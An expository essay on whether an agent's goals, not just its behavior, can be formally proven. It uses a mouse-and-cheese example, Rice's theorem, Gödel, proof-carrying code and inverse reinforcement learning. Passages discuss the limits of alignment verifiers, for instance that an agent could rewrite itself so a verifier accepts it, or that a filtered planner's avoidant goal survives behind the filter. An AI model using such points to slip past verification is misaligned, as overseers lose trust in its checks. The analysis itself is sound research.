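# Whether an agent's goals, as opposed to its behavior, can be formally proven

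## What it would mean to prove a goal

Software engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program will never do a certain thing. Philosophers and AI researchers also talk about what an agent wants. It is an open question whether anyone could prove a statement like "this agent has goal G" about a program, or whether proofs can only cover what the program does.

The question becomes practical when one agent has to rely on another. Suppose a trading program shows a prospective partner its complete source code and says it wants both sides to profit. The partner must then decide what statement to check. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) studies agents in nearly this position, which receive each other's source code and search for mathematical proofs about it before deciding whether to cooperate. One such agent, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that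 its opponent cooperates with it (Levine 2026, *Math for AI safety*). That proof concerns the opponent's action. Some proposals require verifying a goal, which is more demanding. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested that two AIs might merge by building a third, once each had verified that the new AI would "in fact try to optimize" an agreed utility function. This is difficult mostly because it requires showing what the new AI would try to do, and not only what it would do.

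An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that gives its action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation, and its behavior is what it does when that rule runs. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for the outcomes that the agent supposedly prefers. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* treats the utility function as external to the agent. The designer uses it to score outcomes, and the program need not contain a copy of it. So a proof that a program earns the highest possible score on a utility function does not show that the function appears anywhere in the program.

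A formal proof is a derivation in which every step follows from stated axioms by stated rules, so a computer can check it. Proving something about a program also requires a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program should do. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual setup, in which a verifier takes a model of the system, S, a model of its environment, E, and a property, Φ, and answers yes or no. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that violates Φ, and some tools supply a proof with a "yes". The check covers every execution that the model allows, as *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) puts it, whereas testing covers only the executions that are tried.

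For example, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. One result is that single-threaded test programs built from a certain library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The limits on threading and input size are part of the theorem.

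A proof requires a precisely stated property Φ to prove. Wayne (2026) makes this point in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, about a language for specifying systems. "At most one traffic light is ever green" is a property that can be verified, but "The controller wants drivers to be safe" is not, at least not yet. Levine lists precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" among the things the field still needs from mathematicians.

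### A mouse and a piece of cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses an example small enough to check by hand. A mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then moves left or right.

If the mouse never acts at random, its policy is a table with two entries, one for each position of the cheese. There are four possible tables: always toward the cheese, always away from it, always left, and always right. If the utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, their average scores are 1, −1, 0 and 0, respectively.

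Reading both entries in the table is enough to prove or disprove the property "always moves toward the cheese". If the entry for "cheese on the right" is "left", that entry is a counterexample. In Seshia and colleagues' terms, S is the table, E is the pair of possible cheese positions, and Φ is the condition that the move matches the side the cheese is on. The result is as certain as anything in mathematics, but it gives no information about a mouse facing two pieces of cheese, because the table has no entry for that.

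If the property is instead "the mouse wants the cheese", no further fact about the policy could help, because the partner has already read the whole table. But the matter still seems unsettled, since two people could agree on both entries and still disagree about whether the mouse wants anything, because they disagree about Φ.

### Three things that "wants the cheese" could mean

Here, "wants" has a thin sense that implies nothing about feelings or consciousness. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that even a thermostat plausibly has a goal in this sense, such as that the temperature be 70 degrees, whether or not it has anything like a mind.

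On the least demanding reading of the claim, the dispositional one, having goal G means that one would act to bring about G across a stated range of situations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, report that a view of this kind is popular enough that one of its opponents called it the "standard theory" of desire. On this reading, the mouse with the always-toward table wants the cheese over a range of two situations, even though its program is only a lookup table. The partner proved this by reading two entries.

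Many people will doubt that a table with two entries can want anything. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes this objection precise. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Whether a system does this depends on its internal structure, which its inputs and outputs do not settle. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in because its designer was optimizing for that, not because the cap is. The lookup table looks a lot like the bottle cap, since perhaps somebody who wanted the mouse to eat filled in the entries.

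This suggests the structural reading, on which an agent has goal G when a component inside it represents G and selects its actions accordingly. Suppose a second mouse runs a small planner with a variable for whether the mouse gets the cheese. For each possible move, the planner predicts the variable's value, assigns +1 or −1, and then takes the move with the higher number. Its policy is identical to the first mouse's lookup table, so no experiment on their moves could tell the two apart. On the structural reading, only the second mouse has the goal of getting the cheese.

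Chalmers points out that finding a concept inside a system doesn't show that the system has it as a goal, since the system might hold the same content as a belief or merely as a supposition. The planner mouse, for example, records where the cheese is and also scores whether it will get the cheese. Only the scoring looks like a goal. Someone who searched the code for "the cheese variable" could easily find the location record instead, which a mouse trying to avoid cheese would need just as much.

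A test for "selects accordingly" comes from the philosophy of free will. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) holds that an internal state is a difference-making cause of an action if the system would not perform the action without that state, and would perform it with that state in other similar circumstances. Swapping the signs in the planner's scoring step makes the mouse walk away from the cheese in both situations, so the scoring passes. A programmer's comment reading "goal: cheese" above the lookup table would fail, because deleting it would not change any of the mouse's moves. Labels in source code are therefore very weak evidence, which a partner reading an agent's own account of itself should probably bear in mind.

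A third mouse is a problem for both readings. It runs the same planner but with its map reversed, so it predicts that a step to the left will take it to the right. It scores the cheese at +1, picks the move it predicts will reach the cheese, and ends up on the wrong side every time. On the structural reading, it wants the cheese as much as the successful planner does, but on the dispositional reading as stated above, it doesn't, because its moves take it away from the cheese in both situations.

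Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version of the dispositional view, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about in a world where one's beliefs were true. On this version, the third mouse does want the food, because it would eat every time in a world that matched its map. But the partner now has to establish what the agent believes before it can prove what the agent wants, and the two entries of the table are no longer enough for that.

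It is also not obvious that a successful proof should reassure the partner. Levine describes a drone with the friendly goal of delivering a pizza. Its map mislabels a highway as the destination, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. A partner that cares where the pizza ends up would find a proof about the drone's route more useful than one about its goal.

On the remaining reading, the interpretive one, an agent has goal G when ascribing G to it is part of the best overall explanation of the agent. This reading descends from interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to be suitably interpretable as having them. It implies that the mouse with the reversed map can want the cheese after all. Someone who has the code will explain the mouse's moves best by citing a cheese-seeking goal and a bad map, whereas someone who has only watched it move would more naturally conclude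 that it dislikes cheese.

A lot depends on what the interpreter may look at. Chalmers contrasts two philosophers' versions: Donald Davidson's interpreter works from behavior alone, while David Lewis's starts with all the physical facts about a person and works out the rest. For AI systems, Chalmers adds a variant that starts from the algorithm, its current state and the relevant facts about its surroundings. A partner holding the source code is in roughly that position. But it lacks a theory for getting from the code to the goal, and Chalmers says nobody has anything close to a complete one.

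On the interpretive reading, whether a lookup table has a goal also depends on its size. For a table of two entries, "it wants the cheese" explains nothing beyond what the table already shows. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett ascribe beliefs and desires to a system only where doing so explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would, a condition meant to exclude thermometers. If a table covers a million different mazes and the mouse reaches the cheese in every one, "it wants the cheese" summarizes a million entries, and the interpretive reading starts to favor a goal. On the structural reading, size makes no difference, because the larger table is still a table.

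This is the hardest of the three readings to turn into a Φ. "Best explanation" is a comparison, so a proof would need a formal measure of how good explanations are and a way to show that no rival does better. List also objects that defining agency this way makes it depend largely on the observer. List's remedy is to use the test as evidence of goals rather than as a definition of having them. If talk of goals explains a system well, that is evidence that the system really has goals, in the way that a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

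The readings of what a goal is often agree. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a simulated town whose inhabitants are programs built around a language model, each with its memories and aims stored as English sentences. One inhabitant's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. The agent was disposed to bring the party about, a stored sentence about the party shaped its plans, and its day of conversations would be hard to explain without that goal. A partner dealing with an agent like this could do so without deciding which reading is right.

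### A universal method, a single proof, and good evidence

When someone says that goals cannot be proven, it is worth asking which of several claims they mean.

People who say an agent's goals can't be proven may mean that no single method works for all programs. Computer scientists call a question undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly for every program. The standard example is whether a program ever halts, and Rice's theorem extends the result to a very wide class of questions about what programs compute. Chalmers suggests that the halting problem may limit how well goals can be read off code, for example if a system's goals sometimes depend on whether some part of it halts. These limits apply to a method that must work for every program, so they don't prevent anyone from reading a particular program as simple as a table with two entries.

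However, it is often possible to prove that a particular program has a stated property, as the 123 libraries show. An agent that wants to be trusted can help by being a program that is easy to prove things about. The main caveat is that the proof is about S and E, which are models. If the real grid has a slippery floor that E leaves out, the theorem about the always-toward mouse remains true, but the mouse may still not get its food.

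Seshia and colleagues observe that well-chosen tests raise the level of assurance in a system even though they don't prove it correct. How much they raise it depends on what one already knows. Suppose an observer watches the mouse ten times, with the cheese on each side at least once, and it heads for the cheese every time. If the observer knows that the mouse runs a fixed table, these observations prove what both entries are. They aren't a proof if the mouse might be acting at random, because a mouse that moves toward the cheese with probability 0.8 would produce the same record about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). A mouse that counts its trials and turns away on the eleventh would produce it every time. Reading the code would rule out both possibilities. Ten more trials would expose the counting mouse, but not one that first turns away on the hundredth trial.

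A proof checker can confirm that the move always matches the side the cheese is on, or that a certain variable drives the planner's choice, but it cannot confirm that either of these is what "wants the cheese" means. Someone has to argue for that, using cases like the three mice, and others can reject the argument while accepting every line of the proof. An agent proving its goal to a partner must therefore supply both a theorem about its program, which takes two lines for the mouse with the lookup table, and a reason to accept that the theorem expresses the claim.

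## What Rice's theorem rules out and what it leaves possible

People who say that nobody can verify an AI's goals are often thinking of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns extensional properties, which depend only on what a program computes. Two programs that run forever on the same inputs and give the same output on every other input have the same extensional properties. For example, "moves toward the cheese, wherever it is" is extensional, but "has fewer than 100 lines" isn't, because a programmer can add useless lines without changing the program's outputs.

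By Rice's theorem, every extensional property of programs is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do. In the textbook form given in the Open Logic Project's *Rice's Theorem*, C is a set of functions that programs can compute, and A is the set of programs that compute a function in C. If an algorithm can decide which programs belong to A, then C is either empty or contains every function that a program can compute.

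### A mouse that computes before it moves

The mouse example proves this. For any program P, we can write a program for a "delayed mouse" that first runs P, ignores P's output, and then moves toward the cheese. The delayed mouse goes to the cheese every time if P halts, and never moves if P runs forever.

Suppose someone had an algorithm that decides, for every mouse program, whether it always moves toward the cheese. To find out whether P halts, they could mechanically write the delayed mouse for P and give it to the algorithm, which would answer "yes" exactly when P halts. But Alan Turing proved that no algorithm decides halting for every program, so the cheese algorithm can't exist either.

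Some properties do hold for a mouse that never moves, such as "never moves away from the cheese". For these, we change the ending so that the program runs P and then moves away, which violates the property exactly when P halts. The rest of the argument is the same. For any nontrivial extensional property, one of these two constructions works.

Someone who has watched the delayed mouse sit still for an hour can't tell whether it is about to move. This difficulty doesn't come from the number of inputs, since the mouse faces only two situations. A partner could get around it by setting a deadline. Anyone can decide whether a mouse moves toward the cheese within a million steps by running it that long with the cheese on each side. Moving toward the cheese within a deadline depends on the program's speed as well as its output, so this property isn't extensional and Rice's theorem doesn't cover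 it.

*Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) extends Rice's theorem to recurrent networks, which take their own previous state as input, when one treats them as general computing machines.

### Alignment as a property of outputs

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI. The paper assumes we already have a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A model counts as aligned if the judge approves its output on every input. Alignment in this sense depends only on inputs and outputs, so by Rice's theorem no verifier can decide it for an arbitrary model.

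They also give an informal argument that doesn't use the halting problem. Suppose a perfect verifier exists. One could then build a model that contains a copy of the verifier and has access to its own code. On some input, the model runs the verifier on itself. If the verdict is "aligned", the model produces an output that the judge rejects. If the verdict is "misaligned", it produces only outputs that the judge approves. The verdict is wrong in both cases, so no such verifier exists. A program can access its own code by copying the section of memory that holds it. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) uses the same technique to prove Rice's theorem in a few lines.

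The argument applies only to a verifier that always gives a verdict. A verifier that may also return "unknown" can do so here, and then nothing the model does makes that answer wrong. Most practical verification tools can return "unknown".

Melo and colleagues introduce their question as whether an AI really implements its intended goals, but they formalize whether a judge approves its outputs. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) likewise defines an alignment property as a set of functions from inputs to outputs. He argues that safety is about what a system does, not its source code. That is a reasonable view of safety, but neither proof is about goals unless a system's goals are also determined by how it maps inputs to outputs.

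Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that rewrite themselves. He models rewriting as an update rule, a computable function that takes a program and returns its next version. He assumes that programs computing the same function have next versions that also compute the same function, that a program that never outputs anything lacks the property both before and after its update, and that at least one program has the property and loses it when updated. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the update leaves the property's status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem a second time, because "the update leaves the status unchanged" is itself a nontrivial extensional property.

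He concludes that there is no general way to determine whether a system will be safe after its next update, even for someone who knows that it is safe now. That doesn't follow, as his own example shows. The property in the example is halting on every input, and the update rule always returns a program that halts on no input except possibly 0. No updated program has the property, so anyone who knows that the current version has it also knows that the next version won't. The undecidable question in this example is whether the current version has the property.

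His conclusion does hold for some other update rules. Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese whenever it sees any, and runs some long computation when the grid is empty. Its next version runs that computation as soon as it wakes up, and only then looks for cheese. A proof that the current version seeks cheese doesn't show that the next one will, because the next one has to finish the computation first. But an agent that wants to stay trustworthy could refuse such updates and accept only those that come with such a proof for the new version.

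He also argues that any verifier that finishes can check only a limited part of a system's behavior, so some system can always misbehave outside that part. This is true of verifiers that only run tests, but a verifier that reads code can cover infinitely many inputs at once. For example, a program whose only line is "return 0" can be seen from its code to return 0 for every input.

### From behavior to goals

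On the dispositional reading, programs with the same policy have the same goals, because they would do the same things in every situation. Having a particular goal, such as seeking cheese, is therefore an extensional property. It is also nontrivial, since some programs have that goal and others don't. Rice's theorem applies, so no algorithm can determine the goals of every program. The same is true of the interpretive reading if the interpreter works from behavior alone, as Davidson's does.

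Stalnaker's version is less clear because it refers to what the agent believes. If beliefs are internal structures, programs with the same policy could have different beliefs and therefore different goals.

On the structural reading, the lookup-table mouse and the planner mouse have the same policy but different goals, so having a particular goal isn't an extensional property and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it.

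Structural goals can still be hard to verify. Gumbau Mezquita mentions that structural properties, such as having at most 100 states, fall outside the theorem and are decidable. One can count a program's states or search it for a variable called "goal". But that variable may do nothing, like the comment above the lookup table, and a partner would want to know whether it affects what the agent does.

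No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether a planner's scoring ever selects a move. Suppose a mouse contains both the planner and the lookup table. On trial n, it runs some program P for n steps. If P has halted by then, the planner picks the move, and otherwise the table does. Both pick the move toward the cheese, so the mouse's policy is known: it goes to the cheese on every trial, whatever P is. But the planner's scoring selects a move on some trial if and only if P eventually halts. An algorithm that could determine whether the scoring ever selects a move, for every such mouse, would therefore solve the halting problem.

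On the structural reading, the question of what goals an agent has can be undecidable even for a collection of programs that all have the same, fully known behavior. In this respect, structural goals are harder to verify than dispositional ones.

Software engineers face a related problem when they try to trace which values in a program depend on which others. *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics* (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2022) lists one standard form of this analysis among the questions about a program's internals that researchers have shown to be undecidable.

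### Versions of the theorem that cover how a program works

A property is intensional if programs with the same inputs and outputs can differ in it. Several researchers have extended Rice's theorem to intensional properties that meet certain conditions. These conditions help to show which definitions of a goal make it undecidable whether a program has that goal.

In *The intensional content of Rice's theorem*, Asperti (2008) defines a complexity clique as a set of programs that, if it contains a program, also contains every other program that computes the same function with similar complexity. Two programs have similar complexity if their use of time or memory grows at the same rate as inputs get larger. Asperti proves, under weak assumptions about how complexity behaves, that only trivial complexity cliques are decidable.

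Insertion sort and merge sort, for example, both put a list in order, but for a list of length n, insertion sort takes time proportional to n² and merge sort takes time proportional to n log n. Their outputs are the same, so Rice's theorem doesn't cover the difference between them, just as it doesn't cover the difference between the two mice. But Baldan and colleagues use a result like Asperti's to show that no algorithm can recognize exactly the programs that sort in time proportional to n log n.

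Moyen and Simonsen (2017), in *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations*, suggested treating results like Rice's theorem as statements about equivalence relations, which sort programs into classes. In Rice's theorem, two programs are in the same class if they compute the same function. Other relations make finer distinctions. Baldan and colleagues restate a later theorem of Moyen and Simonsen's, under which a set of programs is undecidable if it contains all of one class and none of another, and the relation has an "intricated switching family." This is a collection of computable functions from programs to programs, one for each pair of programs a and b. For each pair, no decidable set can contain every program that the function turns into an equivalent of a and exclude every program that it turns into an equivalent of b.

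That condition is hard to check directly, so Baldan and colleagues give easier ones. They start from a description of each program's run on each input, which could include the output or the running time, and count programs as equivalent when their descriptions match by some chosen standard. The conditions are as follows.

- Composition: given programs a and b and a fixed input x, an algorithm can build a program whose description on every further input y matches that of a when it receives b's result on x together with y. If b never finishes on x, the new program's description must match one that is undefined everywhere.
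- A fair interpreter: a single program can run any program a from its code, and its description while doing so matches a's own.
- Branching: an algorithm can join a and b into one program that matches a when its first input has one chosen value, matches b when it has another chosen value, and is undefined otherwise.
- Unused inputs: an algorithm can give any program an extra input that it ignores, without changing its description.

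If a way of describing programs satisfies composition and has a fair interpreter, then every set that contains all of one class and none of another is undecidable. The same follows from composition together with branching and unused inputs.

Baldan and colleagues mention that the number of different variables a program accesses during a run is a description that fails. It fails because they treat the number as defined even for a run that never ends, which is incompatible with composition. The description "the code contains a variable called goal" fails for the same reason, which is consistent with a text search being able to decide it.

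In a more serious definition of a structural goal, the description of a run records the mouse's move and whether that move was selected by a component that scores outcomes by the cheese. The description is undefined if the mouse never moves. The planner mouse and the lookup-table mouse are now in different classes. The set of programs that seek cheese because of their scoring contains all of the planner mouse's class and none of the lookup-table mouse's class, so the theorem applies if the description meets the conditions.

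Branching and unused inputs cause no difficulty, since code that doesn't run and inputs that the mouse ignores don't change what selected the move. The fair interpreter condition is doubtful. An interpreter that runs the planner mouse's code treats the planner as data and has no scoring component of its own, so people could disagree about whether it has the planner's goal. But the theorem applies without an interpreter if the other conditions hold.

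The remaining condition, composition, raises a problem. Suppose b is a planner that selects "left" in advance, and a carries out whatever move it is given. On its own, a has no goal. But the combined program contains a scoring component, and swapping the signs in its scores would change the move, so List's test would count that component as a difference-making cause. The description of the combined program then doesn't match that of a. Counting only components that respond to the current situation repairs the definition, because it excludes b, which receives no information about where the cheese is. With that repair the conditions seem to hold, in which case no algorithm can recognize every program with the goal.

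A definition that fails the conditions can still be undecidable. The argument about the mouse that switches between a planner and a table shows this, because it used none of these conditions. It relied only on the question of whether the scoring ever selects a move. Any definition of a structural goal that depends on this question is also undecidable, and a definition that doesn't depend on it would probably not interest a partner.

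Baldan and colleagues also conclude that, for any nontrivial extensional property, a verifier that never wrongly approves a program must refuse at least one program from every class, including the classes where all programs have the property. So for every policy that a mouse could have, the verifier refuses some program with that policy. A refusal alone therefore provides no certain information about the program. If a partner's verifier refuses an agent's program, the agent may be able to rewrite itself as a program that behaves identically and that the verifier accepts.

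### Finite systems and restricted languages

Rice's theorem requires programs that can run for any length of time. Melo and colleagues point out that a typical neural network performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. If its input has L bits, the question is decidable, because one can run the network on all 2^L inputs and show each output to the judge. But checking every input can take too long. For 64 bits there are about 1.8 × 10^19 inputs, and a computer that checks a billion per second would need about 585 years. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, which gives roughly 10^236 inputs. Melo and colleagues suggest dividing the inputs into regions where the network behaves in a simple way and checking the regions instead. This helps, but the number of regions can also be enormous.

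They also recommend building AI systems that always halt, because this would make their other properties decidable. That is true if the inputs are also limited. If they aren't, a variant of the delayed mouse shows that some properties remain undecidable. On input n, this mouse runs P for n steps, then moves away from the cheese if P has halted and toward it if not. The mouse halts on every input, but it moves away on some input exactly when P halts, so no algorithm can decide for every P whether the mouse ever moves away.

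An AI agent is most likely to lose its guarantee of halting through loops. A language model generates text one token at a time and might never produce the token that ends it, so developers stop it after a fixed number of tokens. An agent that calls the model repeatedly has no such limit on its calls unless someone adds one. Melo and colleagues propose a system-wide counter that forces the agent into a final state.

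Gumbau Mezquita objects that finiteness helps only with one fixed system at a time. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide which statements hold in all finite structures, and Gumbau Mezquita thinks a self-modifying AI needs a guarantee that covers all of them, because it could turn into any of them. But a machine with a fixed amount of memory can only turn into finitely many things. So even given Trakhtenbrot's theorem, a partner dealing with such a machine has a very large but finite number of cases to worry about.

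Another approach is to allow only kinds of programs that people know how to analyze. Melo and colleagues imagine starting from a few components that provably have some property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many of them.

A small addition to a programming language can make full analysis impossible. Baldan and colleagues discuss programs that may branch arbitrarily, and whose only other operation is to set a variable to a constant plus multiples of variables. A known algorithm finds all the linear equations, such as 2x − 3y = 1, that hold whenever such a program reaches a given point. If programs can also test whether two variables are equal, no algorithm can do this for every program. Baldan and colleagues prove that with such tests, even a language that can otherwise only set a variable to zero, copy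 it or add one to it can express any computation.

Melo and colleagues suggest an easier approach, which is to filter the output. The judge checks each output before the system releases it, and if the judge rejects it, the system instead releases a harmless output that the judge is known to accept. As long as the model inside it halts, the whole system is aligned by construction, and nobody has to analyze the model.

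A proof about a system's behavior can succeed without addressing the goal that people were worried about. For example, a planner that avoids cheese could be placed behind a filter that reverses every move away from the cheese. The combined system always moves toward the cheese, and this can be proven in one line. On the dispositional reading, the system wants the cheese. On the structural reading, the planner still wants to avoid it, though one could argue that the system as a whole has the filter's goal, since the filter represents where the cheese is and determines the final move. The difference may not matter to a partner who will only ever deal with the filtered system, but it should matter a lot to one who thinks the planner might someday run without the filter.

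### Letting the agent supply the proof

An agent that wants its partner to trust it can do most of the verifier's work itself. In proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program also provides a proof that the program has the required property, and the recipient only has to check the proof.

The partner first states the property and the rules by which programs run. The agent then sends its code and a derivation. The partner's checker verifies each step and confirms that the last line states the required property of exactly the code the agent sent. The check always finishes because the derivation has finitely many steps. The delayed mouse is no obstacle if P halts, because its designer can include a proof that P halts.

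The partner doesn't need to trust the agent or know how it found the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, makes this point about programs written by AI. It doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and the model can try again. The checker is a small piece of code, and people can verify it separately.

An agent could prove a structural claim in the same way. For the planner mouse, the theorem might be that it moves toward the cheese on both inputs, and that the same program with the signs of its scores swapped moves away on both. A checker can handle this statement about two programs as easily as a statement about one, even though no algorithm could settle the corresponding question for every mouse.

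This can only help so much, because a partner can't calculate from a program's length how long the shortest proof about it might be. If that were possible, one could decide whether a program halts by checking every possible proof up to that length. An honest agent may therefore be unable to find a proof that exists, and a partner who doesn't receive one can't infer that the claim is false.

### True statements without proofs

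Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a consistent system of axioms includes basic arithmetic, and an algorithm can list its axioms, then the system can neither prove nor refute some statements. Such a system also can't prove its own consistency.

The halting problem shows why there must be gaps. Suppose that a system of axioms F proves no false statements and proves every true statement of the form "P never halts". Then an algorithm could decide whether any program P halts by running P while searching through all the proofs in F. Eventually either P would halt or the search would find a proof that it never halts. Since no algorithm can do this for every program, any F that proves no false statements must fail to prove some true statements of this form.

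One can build a mouse with this problem. On trial n, it checks whether the nth string in a list of all possible strings of symbols is a proof in F that 0 = 1. If so, it moves away from the cheese, and otherwise it moves toward it. If F is consistent, there is no such proof, and the mouse moves toward the cheese on every trial. But a proof of this in F would also prove in F that F is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. A partner who relies on F presumably believes that F is consistent, so they should expect this mouse to behave well, even though the mouse can't prove in F that it will. They could agree to use stronger axioms that prove the consistency of F, but a new mouse built on those axioms would have the same problem.

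Gumbau Mezquita infers from Gödel's theorem that any verifier with fixed axioms will either fail to certify some safe systems or certify some unsafe ones. A sensible partner will choose the first kind and occasionally turn down an agent it could have trusted. How often this happens depends on the agents, and an agent that wants to be trusted has no reason to make its behavior depend on the consistency of arithmetic.

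### Falling costs, and what the new proofs are about

Anthropic reports that verification has historically taken years of expert effort, which made it impractical for most software projects. The company's October 2026 project with its partner Theorem took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude wrote the proofs, and the Rocq proof checker's core verified them, so this was close to proof-carrying code with an AI supplying the proofs.

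The 123 libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many random inputs to see whether it fails. Anthropic turned the expected results of these tests into formal properties. For 239 of the tests' entry points, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition the programmer wrote into the code that should always hold at that point.

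An input of that size can have more than 500 million bits, so the number of possible inputs has over 150 million digits. Nobody could check them one at a time, so the proofs cover them all by following the structure of the code. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026) puts the proofs' total length at about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, which is around 33 lines per instruction.

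Claude managed this although no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will crash. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, since a program could run any program P and then crash on purpose. In some cases the program had the desired property only after Claude patched bugs it had found. Claude didn't find a proof for other targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications of those as well.

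The absence of memory errors isn't strictly an extensional property, because a program can read memory that it shouldn't and still give the right output. So the proofs already cover what happens during a run as well as inputs and outputs. Whether a scoring component selects an agent's moves also concerns what happens during a run, and there is no obvious reason why similar methods couldn't settle it for a program designed to allow such a proof.

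The specification would be harder to come by. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), drawing on experience at a company that verifies software, think that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Their paper, *The proof is in the spec*, discusses an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude formalize a piece of the company's software and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They think such a run is very good at finding bugs but doesn't yet establish that the code is correct. Anthropic could start from tests that programmers had already written, and most programmers agree about what a crash is. Specifying a goal is harder, because there are no existing tests that a program passes only if its goal is the cheese.

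## Why behavior alone does not fix a goal

Someone who can predict what an agent will do in every situation may still not know what the agent wants, because many different goals could produce the same behavior.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the field that studies this problem, tries to infer a reward function from a policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, starting with a reward function and searching for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inferring the reward function requires an assumption about the agent's planner, the part that turns a reward function into a policy. The simplest assumption is that the agent plans perfectly, but even that does not fully determine the reward function.

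### If the agent plans perfectly

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguities that better experiments can remove from "representational" ones, which no experiment can remove. For example, if four places in a maze give a mouse rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, it will behave exactly like a mouse whose rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because subtracting 1 from every reward and dividing by 3 changes only the zero point and the scale.

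The units of a utility function don't affect predictions about a single agent, but they would matter in a merger like the one Dai proposed. If the new AI maximizes the sum of the two old utility functions, the party whose function has larger numbers gets more influence. The parties would have to agree on a common scale, and the policies of perfect planners contain no information about what it should be.

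Observed behavior also cannot rule out a reward function that is the same everywhere. If a mouse gets zero reward whatever happens, every policy is optimal, including always going to the cheese.

Amin and Singh call the other ambiguities "experimental", because they arise when the environment doesn't force the agent to reveal a preference. In one of their examples, an agent in a walled grid always takes a shortest path to square x. Only x may be rewarding, or square y may give a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. An experimenter can move the walls to find out that y is rewarding, and that the agent prefers y if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

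An experimenter who can build any environment can remove this kind of ambiguity to any desired precision. Amin and Singh's method first finds the best and worst places by a knockout tournament, in which the agent chooses between staying where it is and moving to another place. The experimenter can compare many pairs in the same environment. At each remaining place, the agent then chooses between staying and a gamble between the best and worst places, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. For 1,024 places, this takes 10 environments to find the best, 10 to find the worst, and about 7 to measure the values of the rest to within 1% of the range between worst and best.

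Amin and Singh assume that rewards depend only on where the agent is. If rewards can also depend on where it just came from, some ambiguity remains no matter how the maze is rebuilt. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and colleagues, showed that a technique called potential shaping can alter any reward function without changing which policies are optimal. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step from now is worth 0.9 times as much as the same reward now.

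Suppose a doormat in the maze has a potential of 10, everywhere else has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9. The mouse gets 9 extra reward for stepping onto the mat and loses 10 for stepping off. If it walks straight across, the loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9 and cancels the gain. If it waits on the mat, it loses 1 per step, and the discounted total is still zero. A mouse that loves stepping onto the mat and hates leaving it therefore has the same optimal policies, in every maze, as a mouse that doesn't care about the mat.

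A less patient mouse with the same rewards would behave differently. If γ is 0.5, the later loss counts for only 5, so crossing the mat gains the mouse 4 overall, and it will take a detour to do so. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this problem is general. If a method can't detect shaping at one discount factor, the reward function it infers may lead to the wrong policies at any other. An experimenter could remove the ambiguity by changing the mouse's patience, but this requires altering the mouse rather than the maze.

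Skalse and Abate describe a similar problem with chance, but observing the agent in more environments does remove this one. Suppose the floor is slippery, and a certain move leads to cheese half the time and to an empty corner half the time. A mouse with rewards of 2 for the cheese and 0 for the corner averages 1. So does a mouse that hates cheese, with rewards of −100 for the cheese and 102 for the corner. If staying put has a reward of 0, both mice will make the move. But if the chance of reaching the cheese rises to 51%, the second mouse's average falls to −1.02 and it stays where it is. This is why, in Skalse and Abate's theorems, a reward function inferred in one environment can be as wrong as possible in another that is almost identical.

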